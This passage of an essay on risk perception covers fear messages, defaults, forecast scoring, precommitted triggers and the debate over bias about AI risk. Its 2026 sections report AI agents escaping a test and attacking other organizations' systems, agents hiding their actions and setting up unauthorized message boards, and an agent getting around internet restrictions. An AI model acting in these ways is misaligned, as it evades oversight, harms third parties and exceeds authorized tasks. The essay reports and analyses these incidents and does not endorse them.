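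Price also affects purchases. *Homeowners drop flood insurance as FEMA rates rise* (Frank, 2025) reports that nearly 250,000 American households dropped their flood cover in the four years after the government began raising premiums. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have dropped it anyway.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

Slovic and colleagues doubted that graphic accident films would persuade drivers, because a more terrible outcome can seem less likely. Another common concern is that such messages cause panic or make people stop listening.

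*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 papers and found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. A typical person who received such a message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. This is evidence against the claim that frightening messages usually backfire, and the paper found no circumstances in which they reliably made things worse. They worked better when they also told people what to do, and better for one-time actions than for repeated ones. They may therefore be better at getting someone to install a flood barrier than to renew flood insurance every year.

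Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013) combined the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, and that also measured behavior. A greater threat changed behavior only when people had an effective response. Frightening people more is therefore unlikely to help if they are already resigned to a danger.

These results don't rule out avoidance, because experimenters showed the message to people who might otherwise have changed the channel. They are even less informative about overreaction, because Tannenbaum and colleagues counted any movement toward the recommended action as a success. A message that frightened people into paying ten times too much would therefore look very effective.

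### Defaults, longer policies and requirements

Kunreuther and Meyer propose adding flood cover to ordinary home insurance unless the owner opts out. The best evidence that this would work comes from other kinds of insurance. Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993) compared drivers in two states that let them choose between a policy with a full right to sue after an accident and a cheaper one with a limited right. In New Jersey, where the limited right was the default, about 20% paid for the full right. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, about 75% kept it. The states differ in other ways, but the researchers also found a sizable effect when they randomly assigned the default in a hypothetical version of the choice.

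A default works without changing anyone's opinion of the danger, and it lasts as long as the rule does. But owners who don't check will also keep paying a premium that is too high for the risk, so whoever sets the default has to do the cost-loss calculation for them.

Insurance policies that last several years could reduce the number of people who drop their cover after a few dry years. Kunreuther recommends them in Penn Today's *Why don't we better prepare for disasters?*. In a laboratory hurricane game, he and Erwann Michel-Kerjan (2015) found that people strongly preferred two-period policies to one-period ones. This result is only suggestive, because a real insurer would have to fix its price for years even though the risk might change.

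Governments and lenders can also require protection. Slovic and colleagues quote a federal official who told the Senate in 1972 that most people bought fire insurance only after lenders insisted on it. Requirements work less well if nobody enforces them. Federal law requires many mortgaged homes in high-risk areas to have flood insurance, yet Bradt puts coverage there at about 49%.

Seat belt laws provide better evidence, because American states passed them at different times. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) estimated that a law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop drivers for that offense alone, and by about 11 points if they needed another reason to stop them. The laws changed drivers' behavior regardless of what drivers believed about the risk of a single trip.

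### Imagining failure and scoring forecasts

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had students assess a university's plan for an influenza epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticizing it did.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. *Aiding Lay Decision Making* cites research in which people who had imagined an outcome later thought it more likely, so a premortem could make a sound plan look doubtful. The list of possible causes that a premortem produces is more useful than the drop in confidence. A county that imagined its flood warnings failing might list "nobody sent the phone alert" as a cause, and could then check who was responsible for sending it.

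Scoring forecasts measures their accuracy directly. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the Brier score is (p − 1)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) analyzed four years of a forecasting tournament about world events. The organizers had randomly assigned some forecasters to less than an hour of training, and each year they scored 6 to 11% better than those without it. Few debiasing trials have lasted as long or used such a good measure.

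The Brier score barely penalizes forecasters for ignoring a rare risk. If a flood has a 1% chance each year, a forecaster who always says 1% will average a score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% will average 0.0100, where lower is better. Organizations can still use forecasts of more common events, such as how often a gauge will fail, to find out whose judgment to trust.

### Deciding in advance what would trigger action

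People can also agree beforehand on what action to take in response to each observation. This stops them from demanding more proof when an unwelcome warning arrives.

The cost-loss rule and Bayesian updating can help people choose the trigger. Suppose a camp's directors think there is a 2% chance of a dangerous flood on any night of heavy rain, and that moving the children costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. Under the cost-loss rule, they should move the children once the chance exceeds 10%. Raising the chance from 2% to 10% means raising the odds from 1 to 49 to 1 to 9, which takes a sign about 5.4 times as likely before a flood as on other nights of heavy rain. In the dry season, the directors could use old records to find the height at an upstream gauge that is a strong enough sign, and write it down so that nobody has to argue on the night about whether a flood is certain.

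The best trials of asking people to plan when they will act involve individuals. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) sent a company's employees reminders about free flu vaccinations. Among employees who got a plain reminder, 33% were vaccinated. The rate was about 4 percentage points higher among those whose reminder also prompted them to write down the date and time they planned to go.

Evidence about organizations is thinner. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent money to households in Bangladesh after flood forecasts passed a trigger level it had set in advance. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that had received nothing. This suggests that early help works, but it doesn't show that a fixed trigger works better than letting officials decide at the time. It also doesn't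 show how well an organization will keep to a trigger that costs it money, which matters for commitments such as AI companies' promises to pause development.

NASA's repeated waivers of its launch constraint suggest that a trigger will work better if any exception needs approval from someone who loses nothing by stopping. The trigger also needs a deadline, in case the evidence never comes. In 2008, for example, TEPCO's managers could have agreed to fit watertight doors unless the civil engineers ruled out a large tsunami by the end of 2009.

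## The dispute over who is biased about AI risk

Each side in the dispute over AI risk accuses the other of motivated reasoning. People who fear a catastrophe say that the doubters have salaries, reputations and a comfortable picture of the future to protect. The doubters reply that predicting catastrophe brings attention, funding and a sense of importance. Both charges could be true, but they wouldn't settle how dangerous AI is.

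### The charge against people who dismiss the danger

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies dangers from advanced AI, published *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. He reviewed well-known experiments on errors in judgment and asked how each error might affect thinking about human extinction. In one experiment, people offered to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds as to save 200,000. If people are that insensitive to scale, they may treat the death of everyone as only a little worse than a large accident.

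AI developers have more specific reasons to doubt the danger. An engineer who concludes that her company's product might kill everyone has to think less of her shares, her colleagues and the last ten years of her work. She may also find it hard to abandon a project she has put years into. Mark Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai (2000) surveyed auditors of software projects and found some sign of this in 30 to 40% of the projects, with managers continuing to spend on a failing plan. People also tend to like what they see often, so working with a system every day could make it feel safe.

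Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, had known for years the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, but he began to take them seriously only in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. He thinks one reason for the delay was that researchers want to feel good about their work. Few people admit to a motive of this kind. But ChatGPT was also much better than he had expected, so a researcher without that motive might have changed his mind at the same time.

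Another complaint is that doubters demand a detailed story of how AI would kill people, and then dismiss any story as science fiction. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing, though he can't name the move that will beat him. The comparison works only if AI will be as far ahead of people in the real world as the program is ahead of the beginner at chess, and if it will work against them, and both points are disputed.

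Details can also make a danger seem more likely than it is. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters thought a break more likely when the question described it as following a Soviet invasion of Poland, although a break after an invasion can't be more probable than a break for any reason. So if a doubter asks for a detailed scenario, the details may raise his estimate when they ought to lower it.

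### The charge against people who sound the alarm

A 2026 essay in Prospect argues that the AI industry has taught the public to be amazed by it. It claims that companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that the claim that these inventions could end the world is part of the myth. On this view, enthusiasts and people who predict doom are more alike than they seem, since both tell the public how powerful the technology is. The essay suggests that companies have promoted the myth so successfully that their own leaders now believe it, which would make those leaders motivated reasoners rather than liars.

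Much of the complaint is about whose views get covered. According to Prospect, when Coxon and Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers quoted earlier, gave their warnings in September 2026, journalists rarely asked where such claims came from and assumed that the people who build AI must know best. The linguist Emily Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with critics of the industry either ignored or treated as token skeptics. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules written for an imagined future will not limit the power companies already have.

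Status and belonging may matter even to people who earn nothing from AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, and that stories of apocalypse and salvation have always given people a sense of meaning. A person whose friends, job and funding all come from efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe has a great deal to lose by lowering her estimate of the risk, far more than a forecaster with no stake in the subject has to lose by raising his from 0.1% to 2%, and like the engineer, she has sunk costs.

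Prospect's essay is less convincing about the technology itself. It says the real successes of recent years come from systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But general-purpose language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The essay also argues that today's systems are not conscious, and most cognitive scientists agree, but a system can break into a computer without being conscious.

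### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

Near the end of the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky warns that his list of biases could be misused, and he tells readers not to diagnose an opponent's psychology before showing that the opponent has made a mistake. Almost any unwelcome idea can look like the product of some known bias, and anyone can make that sound like a refutation.

Someone's motives matter when we have to take their word for something. A reader who thinks Hubinger would give his warning whether or not the danger was real should ignore his figure of more than 10%. But she has no reason to lower her own estimate, because a warning he would give either way isn't evidence of safety. Likewise, if she thinks a company that sells AI would offer reassurance either way, she should ignore it, but she has no reason to raise her estimate.

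It is possible to check Hubinger's reasons without trusting him. If he argues that tests can't reveal whether an AI system is hiding its aims, his salary has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. But few people can check such arguments themselves, so most of the public debate is about whom to trust.

The Prospect essay says that the real counter-argument to the warnings concerns their framing, not the numbers or probabilities. It may be right that the framing suits the industry, but that argument would hold equally well whether the probability of disaster were 0.01% or 20%. Someone deciding whether to support a precaution still needs an estimate of that probability.

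The two charges of bias also depend on different answers to the question they are meant to settle, which is how likely a disaster is. Psychologists would probably use research on rare events to explain why people ignore AI risk, but that assumes the disputed probability is low. If Hubinger's estimate of 10% in a decade is right, the risk is about 1% a year, roughly the odds of the floods in earlier sections, and nobody needs special reasoning about tiny probabilities to justify a precaution. If the true figure is hundreds of times lower, much of the public is overreacting.

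### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people to find out why people disagree about the risk. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts on AI or related subjects. The group the researchers call "concerned" had 11 experts. Most of the recommendations for this group came from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety and also paid for the project.

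The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse so deep that the world's population or economy stayed tiny for a million years. They read background material, argued online and met in pairs by video, and a moderator asked each person to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

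The skeptical group's median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This small movement owed little to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group had 11 people, so each median was one person's answer.

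Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked people for the best arguments on each side, each side described the other's case much as the other side did. Another commenter on the project noticed one exception. The concerned group's first argument was that human survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics left this out of their summary of the concerned position, although their own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

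Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how the problem is set up. If a catastrophe requires five failures, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five successes, each with an 80% chance, the probability of survival is only about 33%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. People who start from the first calculation treat survival as the default and ask the other side to prove every step, while people who start from the second do the reverse.

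The groups agreed more than one might expect. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned, that AI would do humanity severe harm (extinction, the loss of half the population, or widespread misery) within the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

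The skeptics and the concerned group also disagreed about whether AI systems would tend to develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill every last person, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out when humans arrived. The skeptics also had little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter suggests that the concerned group had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen. That seems right, but as another commenter replies, needing a theory doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

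Rosenberg and colleagues, citing Kunda's work among others, raise the possibility that bias kept the two sides from converging, but their data can't confirm it. Unbiased people might also fail to converge, because moving someone from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't, and few arguments are that strong. In other fields, scholars who work with their opponents don't often give way either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

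For both groups, the most informative event before 2030 would be a change of mind among people they already agreed with. The skeptics would become ten times as worried if superforecasters did, but their estimates wouldn't change at all if three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs. This may be conformity, but it may also be sensible, since each group thinks its own experts are the ones who would notice if something important changed.

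### What podcast guests disagree about

Those 22 people may be unusual. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in public statements. They took 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives, and used language models to break each guest's argument into premises. They sorted the premises into claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgments. Then they paired optimists with pessimists and looked for contradictions between their arguments.

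About 40% of the basic disagreements on existential risk concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts, 19% concerned present facts and 11% concerned values. Present facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39%. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and optimist, agrees with the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

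This agrees with the structured debate and counts against the idea that doubters simply don't care about the future, but it tells us less about bias. In Kunda's theory, people believe what they want to when the evidence is open to interpretation, and forecasts and theories about causes are more open to interpretation than present facts are. So a disagreement full of wishful thinking could look just like the one Koçak and colleagues found. They say they study only the reasoning people express, not why people hold their opinions.

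The method is limited because the guests of one podcast aren't a sample of experts and the models had to guess at unstated premises, including more than 40% of the value judgments. Human coders checked the extracted arguments for 30 speakers.

### Whose forecasts have been better?

If one side is fooling itself about AI, its forecasts might show it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on various global dangers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

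Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four questions about tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. A fair reading of the four results favors the experts by 2 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would give about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results were independent, and all four reflect the same surprisingly fast improvement in language models.

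That is evidence about the speed of progress, one of the main points of disagreement in the structured debate, but not about forecasting in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups were too optimistic about some climate technologies. The researchers found no relation between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

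Worried people make errors too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the predictions of 421 people, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. If fear made them exaggerate, they should have expected too much progress. Their record for 2025 was mixed:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
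|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Score on a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Score on a test of fixing software faults | 88% | 81% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would start rating its models' ability to help with biological and similar weapons as "high", which it did. So they underestimated revenue and some dangers, and overestimated how much the public would share their concern. One might expect the last error from people who spend their time with like-minded people, though many of them probably just picked a round number. Epoch AI notes that most of the forecasters were fairly new to the field and that they had come to the survey through an AI newsletter,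 so they don't represent everyone who is worried about AI.

### What self-interest predicts

The events of 2026 offer a rougher test, because people had to choose between standing by what they had said and protecting their money. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) outlines the incidents. In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and attacked the website of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, and reports of further intrusions by OpenAI's agents followed.

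If warnings about AI are mostly advertising, companies should be glad to publicize incidents involving their own AI. OpenAI generally wasn't. It acknowledged an intrusion into a German wiki around the time Reuters reported it, and when researchers described an attack on a shared software repository, it confirmed the event but called its agents' actions "benign". A defender of the advertising theory could say that a company gains from talk of godlike future machines but not from a lawsuit now. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory would then fit whether companies boasted or stayed silent.

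Futrelle compares the incidents to cockroaches because nobody ever has just one. He may be right, but the incidents may not have happened as close together as they were reported. After the first attack, companies had a strong reason to search their records, and Anthropic's intrusions dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's July report on the disclosure.

Resignations are better evidence of sincerity than statements, because people who resign give something up. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares in the company had vested. In the same week, one researcher from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind announced that they were joining METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. These departures are hard to explain as attempts to raise the value of the companies they left, though Coxon did gain a very large audience.

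But three departures show little about what most researchers believe. If one in a thousand employees at a 3,000-person company is frightened enough to leave, three will go, however calm the rest are. People who stay because they think the danger is small don't make the news. Coxon said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the survey of researchers described earlier doesn't support a claim that strong.

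Executives' calls to slow down are harder to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI reported that month that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown wasn't necessary.

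Executives' calls for a collective slowdown are poor evidence of either sincerity or self-interest. A frightened executive who expects his rivals to carry on would ask for everyone to slow down together, because if he stopped alone he would lose his lead without making the world much safer. A cynical executive whose company is ahead would ask for the same thing to keep the others behind. Zuckerberg's answer is what one would expect from either a sincere skeptic or the head of a company trying to catch up.

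The same doubt applies to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A critic of the industry would have predicted that the company would abandon its commitment while competition was intense, as it did. Yet someone who sincerely believed that a careful company should stay at the front of the field would have dropped the promise too, and might well have thought it naive in the first place.

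OpenAI's pauses were real sacrifices for a company racing against competitors. It stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. In late September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company later shelved the release of a new model that hadn't reliably kept to its authorized tasks in tests. But a model that attacks strangers' computers is also a legal and commercial liability, so OpenAI would have had reason to stop even if nobody there had worried about extinction.

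Self-interest and sincere fear each predict some of what happened, and most of the companies' behavior fits either. The clearest exceptions are the individuals who gave up money. Their choices are evidence that some insiders mean what they say, as Prospect's essay allows. But sincere people can still be wrong, or can believe what they do for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

### Had anyone said what would change their mind?

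The participants in the structured debate had. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to estimate how likely various events were by 2030, and what chance they would then give an existential catastrophe. Here are the median answers to some of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: skeptics | Chance of the event: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: skeptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned |
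|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
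| Countries enforce a pause in AI research for at least six months | 3% | 5% | 0.09% | 9% |

Most of these events would barely bring the groups' estimates closer together. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to the first question would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Even people who weren't stubborn could move this little, because a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. A skeptic at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%. By the same rule, the concerned group couldn't consistently expect to be much reassured if METR found nothing, because they already thought that result more likely.

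Some of the answers look unstable. When asked quickly about two disasters in which AI killed growing numbers of people, the concerned group said these would raise their estimate to 37%. Given an hour to consider a similar question, they gave a median of 17%, below their original estimate. They may have decided that such disasters would make governments act, or the result may be noise from a small group.

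The attack on Hugging Face comes close to the first two events. METR's August 2026 report found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they had set up without permission. The agents also tried to hide what they had done. The first event requires a finding that AI can survive in the outside world while people try to switch it off. The attack didn't settle that, since OpenAI was able to contain the agents. The second depends on whether the agents were seeking power, and METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored.

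Both groups could take the incident as support for their view. A skeptic might say that this was a badly secured test in which software went too far in pursuit of a score and people stopped it before anyone was hurt. A concerned participant might answer that the agents took control of other people's computers because it was useful for another goal, just as the theory predicted. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Rosenberg and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, and suggested that people who expect danger imagine an alarming version of each event, while people who don't expect it imagine a version that only technically counts.

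Suppose both groups agreed that such an attack was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't. The skeptics should then move from 0.12% to 0.24% and the concerned from 20% to 33%. They would be further apart in percentage points, though both would have learned the same thing. So continued disagreement after the summer of 2026 can't show who failed to update. Finding that out would require asking the same 22 people again and comparing their new answers with those from 2023.

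Other participants in the public argument are harder to hold to account. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and nobody would survive to confirm this if it were true. They would need to commit to smaller predictions that could be checked earlier. Critics who object to the industry's framing would also need to commit to testable predictions, because no incident, however serious, would show that companies don't benefit from talk about their own power.
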